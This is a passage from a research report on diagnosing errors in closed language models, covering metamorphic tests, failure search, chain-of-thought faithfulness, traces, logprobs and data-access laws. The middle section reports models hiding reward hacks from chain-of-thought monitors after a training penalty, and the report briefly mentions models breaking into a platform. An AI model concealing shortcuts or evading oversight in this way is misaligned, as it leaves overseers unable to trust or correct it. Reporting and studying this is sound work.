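The deadline case also shows the limits of this approach. A model that always adds 30 days passes both tests but is always wrong. The relation can also be faulty. If the later deadline falls on a public holiday, the court may extend it by a day, and a correct pair of answers will look like a violation.

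In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) collected 191 metamorphic relations from earlier work and used 36 of them to run about 560,000 tests on three models. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) gives a typical example of a relation: replacing a word with a synonym should not change whether a model classifies a review as positive.

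Huang and Zhang use a similar relation for moral questions, which have no agreed answer key. They ask whether an action was wrong and, in a separate request, whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these, so they measure the bias towards "yes" as

$$\beta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{wrong?}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{acceptable?}) - 1$$

If a model says "yes" 40% of the time to the first question and 30% to the second, $\beta$ is −0.3, so the model favours "no" whichever question it is asked. Pressure from the user shifted models towards "no", which would have looked like a change of moral opinion in a test with only one of the two questions.

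### Automated search for failure patterns

The office started with a known error. Other investigators who want to find out what kinds of question a model gets wrong can have another model search for them. *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the questions in an existing benchmark. A language model, GPT-5.2 in the main experiment, writes new questions by moving to a new topic or making small changes to an earlier question. It uses web search and a Python interpreter to establish the answers.

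The search decides where to look next by giving each branch $b$ of related questions a score:

$$\text{score}(b) = \frac{\text{failures in } b}{\text{tries in } b} + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(\text{tries in parent})}{\text{tries in } b}}$$

Here $\beta$ is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The first term favours branches where the tested model often fails, and the second favours branches the search has hardly tried. The software then groups similar failures, and a language model describes what each group has in common. Its input also includes some of the nearest questions that the tested model got right, to show where the problem stops.

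Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models, four of them closed. Depending on the starting benchmark, Grok 4.1 Fast failed 35–47% of the generated questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash 38–54% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 50–68%. Each question cost less than $0.10. The search produced 11 groups of failures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 2 from the existing benchmarks.

These percentages don't show how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the search was designed to find failures. The groups also need checking. About half of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures and a third of Grok's appear to fit no group. GPT-5.2 both wrote the questions and judged the answers, so its own mistakes could look like weaknesses in the other models, although people reviewed a sample of the results. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) suggests checking discovery methods by trying them on data where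 the failure patterns are already known.

A group of similar failures describes an error without establishing its cause. If ProbeLLM reported that a model "confuses tribunal deadlines with court deadlines", someone would still have to test that explanation with minimal pairs.

### Forty variants and a lucky winner

The more versions of a prompt an investigator tries, the more likely it is that one will do well by chance. Suppose that the office tests 40 paraphrases 20 times each, and the model's true success rate is 15% on all of them. Each paraphrase has a 2.2% chance of getting at least 7 right answers. The chance that at least one of the 40 does so is

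$$1 - (1 - 0.022)^{40} \approx 0.59$$

The office would then appear to have found a wording that more than doubles the original score. The simplest protection is to send the highest-scoring paraphrase another 20 times and ignore the first 20 results. If its high score was due to luck, the new score will probably be about 3.

Statistical corrections also help. The strictest simple one divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00125 for 40 tests. The pasted rule passes, with a p-value of about 0.0000004. A paraphrase with 7 right answers against 3 for the original has a p-value of 0.27, so it would fail even without a correction.

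Corrections for multiple tests cover only the tests that the investigator counts, but choices in the analysis can also change a result. In Sarkar's study of prompt structure, one setting could be read as an absolute or a relative tolerance, and either 50 or 80 of 98 cases counted as stable, depending on the reading. Huang and Zhang corrected for nine main tests, but chose them after a first look at the data. They therefore repeated their comparison of two kinds of objection, opinions and disputes, on 80 new questions with reworded objections. The separation between the two was smaller but still clear.

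Automated diagnosis makes the problem worse because software can try so many explanations. *EvalRx* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for patterns in a model's errors, turns them into hypotheses and sets the details of each test before running it. To find out why a small open model was bad at sorting words, the system made 44 measurements and selected 15 for statistical testing, of which 7 remained significant after the correction. It then added an instruction to copy the words exactly, which raised accuracy on held-out questions from 12.0% to 25.6%.

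The fix is better supported than the diagnosis. There were too few examples to set some aside, so the system tested its hypotheses on the same examples that had suggested them. It used new examples only to confirm the fixes. In another case, a different procedure raised a model's accuracy on audio questions from 43.0% to 60.2%, but none of the proposed causes had enough support, so the team reported the improvement and left the cause unresolved. Similarly, the office knows how to get the right deadline from the model but doesn't know why the model gets it wrong.

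### Whether a changed prompt asks a different question

A critic could object that the office never explained the original wrong answer, because it sent different prompts and the model may process those differently. The objection applies to every method except repetition, which keeps the prompt the same.

Huang and Zhang's results support the objection. When they changed only the format in which models gave their answers, the rankings under disputes agreed only moderately between formats (correlations of 0.30 to 0.63), so the format had changed part of what they were measuring. Deleting text can cause a similar problem, because a prompt missing half its sentences is unlike anything a user would write.

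Even an engineer with full access to the weights has to change something to find a cause. A change is better evidence when it alters nothing besides the suspected cause, so minimal pairs and placebos are more convincing than a complete rewrite. For the same reason, agreement between methods is stronger evidence than one large improvement. In the deadline case, pasting in the rule and splitting the task both point to the number of days as the cause.

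These experiments show why the model usually says 2 April, but the particular reply that first misled the office may have had an additional cause, such as a fallback to another model. Only a record of that request could reveal such a cause.

The office can also test its explanation on questions that it has not altered. If the model applies the 30-day limit to every tribunal, it should make the same mistake about other tribunals. Suppose the employment tribunal allows 42 days. An answer of 30 would support the explanation. A correct answer of 42 would mean the explanation is too broad, and the office should then look for a cause specific to housing appeals.

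## Evidence from stated reasoning, probabilities and stand-in models

So far the law office has used only the model's final answers. It could also read the reasoning the model wrote before answering or, if the model works as an agent, go through its actions one by one. It could compare the probabilities the model assigned to "21" and "30", or look for the same mistake in an open-weight model. All of these can suggest causes the office would not have thought of, which it can then test by changing the input.

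### How much reasoning the APIs return

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes before it answers. Companies now hide most of this text. According to the *Thinking* page of Anthropic's API documentation, no setting returns Claude's original reasoning. Users can get a summary written by a different model, but recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 omit it by default. If a user asks one of these models to include its reasoning in the answer, the API may refuse the request.

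OpenAI also hides the reasoning in its API, although each response includes the number of reasoning tokens. It has offered summaries of the reasoning for some models, such as o3 and o4-mini, according to its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. A reply in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary* says that only verified organisations can get these summaries, and that o3 sometimes returns none, particularly when the request includes tools. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries that users can switch on.

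Users of an open-weight model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss can read its reasoning in full, as OpenAI explains in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. They can also edit the reasoning, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's API does not allow this experiment, because it returns the full reasoning only in encrypted form and users have to send it back unchanged.

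Summaries make missing information hard to interpret. If a summary doesn't mention a 30-day limit, the model may never have written about one, or the summarising model may have left it out.

### Does the text mention what drove the answer?

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reveals what led to the answer. Testing this requires knowing the real cause, so they usually plant one. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) added hints to questions and examined the cases in which a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%.

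The office could run a small version of this test by adding a letter with a wrong date to deadline questions that the model normally answers correctly. Suppose that in 100 requests the model switches to the letter's date 40 times, and its reasoning mentions the letter in 10 of those. The apparent rate of faithfulness is 25%. But if the model gives that date 5 times in 100 without the letter, the letter probably caused only about 35 of the 40 switches, and the rate is closer to 29%.

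With rates this low, the office can learn more from what appears in the reasoning than from what is missing. If a 30-day limit appears there, it is a good lead, but the limit may have caused the error even if it is never mentioned. A mention isn't proof, since a model can discuss a letter at length without the letter affecting its answer.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to get a high mark in training without doing the task properly. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

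Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end; hacks the model did not mention rose from 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who counted only hacking words would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half.

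In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the figures don't show how often Gemini 4 hides shortcuts. But outsiders usually can't find out whether a company has put similar pressure on a closed model, so they can't tell how much it means when the model's reasoning doesn't mention a shortcut.

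Reasoning text may also become less useful as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models had little control over what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was much better at this, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can increase this control. Better pretraining also helps models solve problems without writing out any steps. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect indicators, but it expects the reasoning of more capable models to be harder to monitor. Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that safety researchers already suspect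 OpenAI's Astra of doing less of its reasoning in visible text.

### Asking the model why

If the office asks the model why it said 2 April, the model may have to answer without the reasoning behind its first answer. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 receive the earlier messages of a conversation but not their own earlier reasoning, so they can only reconstruct a plausible explanation from those messages. GPT-5.6 models do receive their earlier reasoning by default, but that only helps if the reasoning reflected how the model reached its answer.

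Michaelov and colleagues cite work showing that models' descriptions of their own past or future behaviour can be inaccurate. The office can check for this by inserting an answer the model never gave, say 9 April, into the conversation as if the model had written it. If the model explains 9 April just as fluently, its explanation of 2 April deserves little weight.

An explanation can still be useful if it leads to a prediction. If the explanation is that the model applied the general 30-day limit for appeals, the office can check this with its questions about the county court and the employment tribunal, without trusting the explanation.

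### Finding the wrong turn in a trace

When a model works as an agent, the harness can record every action and its result in a trace, which often shows where a task went wrong even if the reasoning is hidden. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biological data, compared Claude Opus 5 with Fable 5.1 on biology tasks. One task asked how many structural variants (large differences in DNA) a person carried. The data contained many insertions and deletions shorter than 50 base pairs, which should not have counted, but the tool filtered out only those shorter than 20. Only Fable changed the cutoff. In another task, several tools reported different numbers of deletions. Fable counted only deletions that at least two tools had found, while Opus counted every deletion that any tool had found, and its total was far too high.

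Both mistakes show up in the commands, and the evaluator can test each explanation by correcting the one step and rerunning the rest.

ARC Prize used traces to study failures in much longer runs. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, but one can learn almost nothing from these scores about what either model did wrong. ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for every public game, had AI coding agents compare 160 replays with these strategies, and checked the findings by hand. The table shows four of the games Opus 4.7 played.

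| Game | What Opus worked out | Where it went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| cd82 | By step 4, that one action rotates a container; by step 6, that another pours or dips paint | It never combined the two to reproduce the target picture |
| cn04 | At step 23, that it should rotate a shape and then place it | It tried to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was following a false sign of progress |
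| ka59 | How to finish level 1, in 37 actions | It misread what a click does, and on level 2 it kept clicking on targets to "fill" them |
| ar25 | At step 4, that movements are mirrored; at step 227, on level 2, that the mirror line can move | It drifted into rules that did not exist, such as punching holes |

The most instructive trace is from ka59, where Opus's reasoning shows that it misunderstood what a click does but finished level 1 anyway because the level was easy. The level 1 score alone would lead an evaluator to conclude that Opus understood the game. The mistake made Opus fail level 2, which required matching shapes and pushing them. An evaluator who looked only at level 2 would miss that the mistake was already there in level 1.

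An evaluator can test this by restarting the game at the end of level 1 and telling the model what a click does. If the model then solves level 2, the misunderstanding probably caused the failure. If it still fails, something else was also wrong.

A trace reliably records what the agent did, but the reasoning beside the actions has the same weaknesses as any other chain of thought. In ARC Prize's standard test, GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning, so ARC Prize ran it again in an "analysis mode" that encouraged it to describe how it interpreted the game. Those descriptions come from different runs than the official score, and a model that has to explain itself at every step may play differently.

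Wrong answers can also have causes outside the model. ARC Prize concluded that Opus settled too quickly on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. In ar25, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. The official harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and the same deletion may have kept GPT-5.5 from settling on a theory. This is uncertain because the analysis runs may have handled memory differently, but rerunning GPT-5.5 with its reasoning retained would test it.

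The timing of events in a trace can also help distinguish between causes. In 10,552 runs of Fable 5.1, LatchBio got many refusals. On biosecurity tasks, most came almost instantly, which suggests that a filter had blocked the question itself. On the other benchmarks, most came after the model had started work, typically after four commands. LatchBio suspects that the data triggered these later refusals, since 40% of the refused runs had opened a file in a common format for biological data. Reading the data is a normal first step in any analysis, so this figure would be more informative alongside the share of unrefused runs that opened such a file.

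### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

With logprobs, which also help detect changes to a served model, an evaluator can see how close the model came to a different answer. For a prompt $x$ and two candidate answers $a$ and $b$, the margin is

$$m = \log P(a \mid x) - \log P(b \mid x)$$

Suppose the office asks for only the number of days, and the API returns log probabilities of −0.16 for "30" and −2.00 for "21". The margin is 1.84, so the model assigns "30" about 6.3 times the probability of "21". The office then adds the tribunal's full name to the question, and the margin falls to 0.90. The probability of "21" has roughly doubled, from 14% to 28%. In 20 text answers, the number of correct ones would rise from about three to about six, which could easily be chance. With log probabilities, the office needs only a handful of requests to see the difference and rule out rounding as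 the cause.

Comparing probabilities can also reveal knowledge that a model's most likely answer doesn't show. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgot her pillow and filled an old sweater with something instead. The model's first choice of word may be unremarkable, so it is more informative to check whether the model gives a higher probability to "leaves", which is unusual but possible, than to "water", which is impossible. Researchers test grammar similarly, by comparing the probability of a correct sentence with that of a nearly identical incorrect one.

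The two candidates need to be comparable. A long answer usually has a lower probability than a short one because its probability is a product over more tokens. The model may also split the probability of one answer between "21", "twenty-one" and "three weeks". Once a reasoning model has written in its reasoning that the deadline is 2 April, it will give that date a probability close to 1 in its answer, however uncertain the answer was at the start.

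The main obstacle is getting the probabilities. Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1, both now old, that returns the probability of any token the user chooses. At best, current APIs give logprobs for the tokens the model wrote and a few alternatives to each. If "21" is not among them and the least likely alternative returned has a logprob of −6, the office learns only that "21" has a probability of at most 0.25%. Most of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues tested returned no logprobs at all.

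### Why stated confidence is a poor substitute

A user who can't get logprobs can ask the model how sure it is, but the model generates a reply like "I am 90% confident" in the same way as any other text. Michaelov and colleagues point out that language models have no direct access to their own output probabilities. If a doctor asks a model for its three most likely diagnoses with a probability for each, these figures may not match the probabilities the model would assign to the diagnoses as answers.

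Asking a model for a judgement can also change the task. To say which of two sentences is grammatical, the model needs to understand the question as well as the grammar. According to Michaelov and colleagues, this favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models, so it could make closed models look better than open ones for reasons that have little to do with grammar.

Stated confidence can still be useful if the office checks it against results. If the model gives 50 answers about deadlines with a stated confidence of 90%, and 30 are right, the office should treat "90%" as about 60% for questions of that kind. It would have to repeat the check for other subjects and for every new version of the model. Repeating the question is a slower but more direct way to estimate how likely the model is to give a particular answer.

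A false answer can have a high probability, however the evaluator measures it. For example, a model that learned the wrong limit from many web pages may give that limit a probability of 0.99.

### Studying the error in an open-weight model

If an open-weight model makes the same mistake, an evaluator can look for the cause there. This takes four steps:

1. Reproduce the error in the open-weight model, along with the cases that the closed model gets right.
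2. Find the cause, for example by attributing the wrong answer to parts of the input or by changing the model's internal computations.
3. Work out what this cause predicts for questions that nobody has asked the closed model yet.
4. Ask the closed model those questions.

Suppose the office finds an open-weight model that also answers 2 April. Attribution shows that the word "appeal" pushes this model strongly towards 30 days, and that "housing tribunal" hardly affects it. The office's earlier paraphrases all kept "appeal". If the closed model has the same weakness, it should do better when the question says "challenge the order" instead.

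The office doesn't need its own hardware for this. Michaelov and colleagues mention two services, the National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and its European counterpart, that give researchers free access to the internal states of widely used open-weight models.

The method assumes that both models make the error for the same reason. Giving the same wrong answer is only weak evidence of that. How much a successful prediction adds depends on how surprising it would otherwise be. If $e$ is the result of the test, then by Bayes' rule

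$$\frac{P(\text{same cause} \mid e)}{P(\text{different cause} \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid \text{same cause})}{P(e \mid \text{different cause})} \times \frac{P(\text{same cause})}{P(\text{different cause})}$$

Say the office starts at even odds that the cause is the same, and expects the new wording to help 90% of the time if it is. If the wording would also help 60% of the time when the cause is different, success raises the probability of a shared cause from 50% to 60%. If it would help 10% of the time when the cause is different, success raises that probability to 90%. The office should therefore look for predictions that would probably fail if one of its other explanations were true.

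Closed models may give wrong answers for the same reasons as open ones, because developers train many models on similar text from the public web, and the models may well pick up similar habits from it. GPT-5 mini, for example, accepted Mo and colleagues' invented drug names much as open models did. The names' endings are therefore a plausible explanation for GPT-5 mini too, but the measurements of the endings' effect come only from open models.

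Other results give less reason to rely on stand-in models. In Tan and colleagues' study, an instruction clearly influenced a larger model, but the word "commas" in it had little effect on the smallest model from the same family. If a cause can differ between two sizes of one model, it can certainly differ between a small open model and a much larger closed one. In Huang and Zhang's tests, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in to different kinds of objection, so someone who studied one to explain the other would probably have identified the wrong kind as the cause.

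The stand-in also has to match the served system. If a search tool or hidden system prompt caused the closed model's error, an open-weight model without either might make the same error for an unrelated reason.

Testing several open-weight models from different developers makes the inference safer. If "appeal" has the same effect in all of them, it is more likely to have that effect in the closed model. If only one model shows the effect, the office has probably found a quirk of that model. A failed prediction is also useful, because it counts against a shared cause before anyone does more work on the stand-in. But even a long series of successful predictions would support only the claim that the closed model behaves as if it had the same mechanism. Confirming the mechanism would require looking inside the closed model, which only the company and those it gives access can do.

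## Agreements and laws that would open data to evaluators

Here, "open-data agreement" means any arrangement that opens data to evaluators on stated terms, whether a law, a private contract or a company's public promise. The term does not name any standard contract. Arrangements differ in which data they open, who may see it and what those people may publish. A law office that wants to explain why a model gave a wrong deadline needs different records from a team that wants to rerun a benchmark, and most arrangements help one much more than the other.

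### Reporting train-test overlap

The most modest proposal for training data would have developers search their own data for a public benchmark's questions whenever they report a score on it, and publish how many they found. Developers would keep the data themselves. In 2024, 9 of 30 developers gave enough information to judge the overlap between their training data and benchmarks, and 3 more supplied some information when researchers asked.

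An overlap report would let readers calculate separate scores for the questions that were in a model's training data and those that were not. The chemistry team in the first section tested a closed model that got 80 of 100 questions right but only 62 of 100 new ones. If the developer reported that 40 of the original questions were in the training data and that the model got 38 of those right, readers could work out that it got 42 of the other 60 right, or 70%. The remaining gap between 70% and 62% would be about one standard error, so chance could explain it.

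The split depends on the accuracy of the search, and a search for shared wording misses most paraphrases, as Spiesberger and colleagues found with Olmo 3. The 40 questions may also have been easier than the rest, since textbook questions are the most likely to appear widely on the web. Evaluators would learn little from the report about a particular wrong answer, except whether the model had seen the question.

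*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed train-test overlap. The difference from the nine developers counted in the earlier study doesn't show that reporting declined, because the two studies covered different developers and set different standards. The index also found that companies gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations.

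The average score in the index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of this fall is probably due to changes in how the index was compiled. Wan and colleagues changed the indicators and added companies, including xAI, which scored 14. Every company submitted a report about itself in 2024, but in 2025 the team had to gather the information on six of the 13. Some companies also disclosed less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs published how much computing power it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

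Companies that offer downloadable weights are not necessarily open about their data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered open-weight models but averaged 30 in the index, ten points below the average for all companies. IBM scored 95, so a high score is possible. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of these topics, and suggest considering whether governments should require it.

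### The EU's training-data summaries

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models to publish a summary of the training data, using a template from the European Commission. But the Commission had no power to enforce this for the first year.

The largest companies published very little that year. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reproduces everything OpenAI, Google and Mistral had disclosed about the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral's new models. Each description is a short paragraph, and OpenAI's is a single sentence listing information from the public internet, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers provide or generate.

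Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, assessed the five full summaries they could find by March. Four met the standard, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, but Microsoft's summary for Phi did not. OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. They argue that if small teams can write a summary, rich companies can too. This is convincing about the effort but less so about the legal risk, which is much greater for a company that has trained on books and articles without permission. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle one such case.

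Enforcement began on August 2, 2026, and the Commission can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission said that the duties it would enforce include publishing training-data summaries (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*). On August 24, its AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reads them as a sign that the office expects companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office can use such requests to learn what a company has done, but the public gets nothing new to read until the company publishes a summary.

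California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, similarly requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate size and whether the data includes copyrighted material. xAI challenged the law in court, arguing among other things that it forces companies to give up trade secrets.

### Whether a summary could explain one error

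Suppose the company behind the model that dated the town's bridge to 1931 published a full summary on the EU's template. Companies using the template can give the amount of data in broad ranges and are asked to list the top 10% of domain names by volume of scraped content. A local history society's website would probably not be on that list even if the company had scraped it. If it were listed, an evaluator still wouldn't know whether the company had kept the page about the bridge, or what year the page gave.

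The summaries are therefore too coarse to explain individual errors. They are more useful for broad questions, such as which languages a model learned from or whether the company trained it on users' conversations. Google already discloses in its short description of Gemini 3 that the training data includes people's interactions with the model, subject to Google's terms and users' privacy settings. Anyone who types an unpublished test into a chat product should check those settings first.

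Companies object that details of their data are trade secrets. Open Future replies that a complete summary would reveal no real secrets, because all the large developers train on more or less the same public data and would list nearly identical domains. This is plausible, but it also means the lists would be of little help to evaluators, who couldn't use two matching lists to explain why one model answers 1931 and the other 1913. The cause may be how each company filtered and weighted the data, and those details are also likely to be the valuable secrets.

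Copyright is a separate obstacle, because a developer that released its training text would be republishing other people's books and articles. The developer could instead let evaluators search the data without downloading it. An evaluator would submit the name of the bridge and the year 1931, and the developer would reply with the number of documents that contain both. OLMoTrace already searches trillions of tokens in seconds, so such a search is feasible. The evaluator would learn whether a page with the wrong year was in the data, but not whether that page caused the error.

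A company might still refuse because the replies could become evidence in a lawsuit. Blankvoort and colleagues suggest that avoiding liability is one reason developers became more secretive about their data. An independent auditor could run the searches confidentially, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

### The records behind a score

Evaluators also withhold some of their own data, often publishing only an average score. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call for evaluators to publish the result for every question in a common format. The team built OpenEval, an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test questions, to show that this is practical.

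How much others can check depends on how much of the record an evaluator releases:

| What the evaluator releases | What others can check | Risk to the test |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | Very little | None |
| A mark for each numbered question | Whether two runs differ by more than chance; which questions almost every model fails | Very small |
| Marks and the models' answers | Whether the grader was fair; how many answers were refusals | The answers may give away the questions |
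| Questions, answer key, answers and marks | Whether the key is right | The questions may end up in training data |

Jiang and colleagues consider two objections, the extra work for researchers and the risk of contamination, and judge both manageable compared with the harm from decisions based on untrustworthy scores. They are probably right about the work, since a harness has to collect the individual results to compute the average. Contamination is the harder problem, because the most useful data to release also carries the greatest risk of it. The question-by-question test that the evaluator used on the March and May runs needs only the data in the second row of the table. But faulty questions and answer keys caused most of the apparent errors in Ansari and colleagues' physics audit, and outsiders cannot find these faults without the data in the last row.

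Leaderboards also need an audit trail that links each published number to the run it came from. It should include the date, model version, settings, failed requests and any runs that the evaluator left out. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* offers a good example. For its first two benchmarks, the foundation publishes its settings along with the models' outputs, costs and scores on individual tasks. For ARC-AGI-3, it publishes replays of the games. However, it bases each score on a single run, so even a complete record can't show how much results vary between runs.

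### Private questions with a public design

*Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, proposes a compromise in which evaluators keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is mainly the questions and answer key, and the design is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so.

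Their model is the SAT, the American university entrance test. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Economic theory offers some support for this kind of secrecy. The paper describes an economic model in which an examiner says in advance only that one of two marking schemes will apply, so the candidate has to prepare for both.

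Keeping test questions secret is much harder with closed AI models than with the SAT. A student remembers only a little of the test, but an evaluator has to send a closed model every question in full, and the company can store them all. The US government's face recognition test avoids this problem because NIST runs the companies' software on images that the companies never see. Evaluators can't do the same with a closed language model because the company keeps the software.

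Truong and colleagues also count the marking rule and the method of combining marks as private content. Evaluators should publish both, since they can do so without revealing any questions, and readers can't interpret an agent's score without knowing whether the agent had to succeed once or on every attempt.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in a benchmark harder to find. Only the owner of a private benchmark can check its answer key, and the owner may have little reason to look for errors. Truong and colleagues add that some owners of private benchmarks sell access or advice to the companies they rank. One remedy would be to publish the questions and answers once a new set has replaced them, when disclosure no longer matters. Outsiders could then check the old answers for mistakes.

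### ARC Prize and the 30-day rule

Evaluators who have to send private questions to a company can ask for a zero-retention agreement, in which the company promises not to keep the requests. This removes one way for the questions to reach later training data. But outsiders cannot check that the company keeps its promise, and the agreement does not protect questions that leaked earlier.

ARC Prize requires such an agreement from every company whose models it tests. It still calls the tasks it tests them on "semi-private" because it accepts that some may leak over time. It keeps a second, more restricted set for its own competition and moves to a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

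In June 2026, this policy conflicted with Anthropic's terms for Claude Fable 5, which required the company to retain requests for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its official tests on those terms, but offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

ARC Prize and Anthropic seem to have found a solution. ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. If ARC Prize followed its policy, Anthropic must have agreed to zero retention. But the list dates these scores June 9, the day Fable 5 was released, so readers can't tell when ARC Prize tested the model or on what terms. Fable 5 has no score on ARC-AGI-3, but this isn't good evidence of a continuing dispute, because several other recent models, including one from Google, have none either. Fable 5.2, released in November,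 has scores on all three benchmarks.

ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing scores on its public and semi-private tasks. Companies can train on the public tasks, which may raise their models' scores on those tasks. If the gap between the two sets narrows over time, the semi-private tasks may have leaked. This test becomes useless as scores approach 100%. On ARC-AGI-1, where the public tasks are easier, a model that scores 98.5% on the semi-private tasks can do at most 1.5 points better on the public ones, whether or not anything leaked.

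The gap is also hard to interpret on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize considers the public games harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private ones, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games with the official harness. It may have learned something about the public games in training, but the difference is too small to show that. ARC Prize accepts a difference of up to 15 points when it checks results that other people submit.

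Zero retention makes errors harder to explain, because if the company deletes a request at once, nobody can look up which filter flagged it or what a hidden tool returned. Evaluators who want both protection and explanations could demand zero retention for their private questions and let the company keep records of a matching set of public ones.

### Old versions and usage records

Pinned model versions are available only until the company retires them. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. The commitment makes it possible to run a retired Claude model again, but gives outsiders no right to do so. Reproducing an old score would also require the system prompt, filters and serving software used at the time.

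Records of real conversations would show how often users encounter a given error, which benchmarks can't measure. The main objection to sharing them is privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and legal disputes, and these details can identify them even after their names are deleted.

A company could publish counts instead of conversations and protect them with differential privacy. This technique adds random noise to each count, so that the published figure reveals almost nothing about any one person. If $c$ is the true number of users, and each user counts at most once, the company publishes

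$$\tilde{c} = c + \text{Laplace}\!\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where the second term is a random number whose typical size is $1/\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means more noise and more privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. Suppose 400 tenants asked about housing appeals and the model gave them the 30-day limit. The published figure would probably be within a few of 400, which is easily accurate enough to show that the error is common. If the model had misled only two tenants, the noise would hide it. Such counts can therefore measure common errors but not explain rare ones.

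The privacy objection largely doesn't apply when users ask for records of their own requests. The law office could not rule out that a fallback or some other hidden component had affected the first wrong answer. An API could settle this by returning with each reply a record of the exact model version, any filter that intervened and any tool that ran. Anthropic's API already provides part of this record, the name of the model that answered. With a complete record, the office would know which component to suspect, but still not why the model gave a 30-day limit.

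Some evaluators need legal protection more than data. Companies' terms of use often forbid bypassing safeguards, so researchers who test those safeguards risk losing their accounts or being sued. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbour", in which companies would promise not to punish good-faith research. This would let more people test closed models, but it wouldn't give them more access to a model than other customers have.

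### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In the autumn of 2026, two companies began letting outside evaluators work in their offices. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind a recent incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Tests of finished models have the same limit with ordinary errors that come from a training document, since these also arise during development.

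In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that METR staff had started to receive "employee-like" access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Dmytro Sizov (2026) reported for the Ukrainian site InternetUA that six METR employees got Anthropic laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk teams.

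OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares Anthropic's arrangement with two of OpenAI's.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
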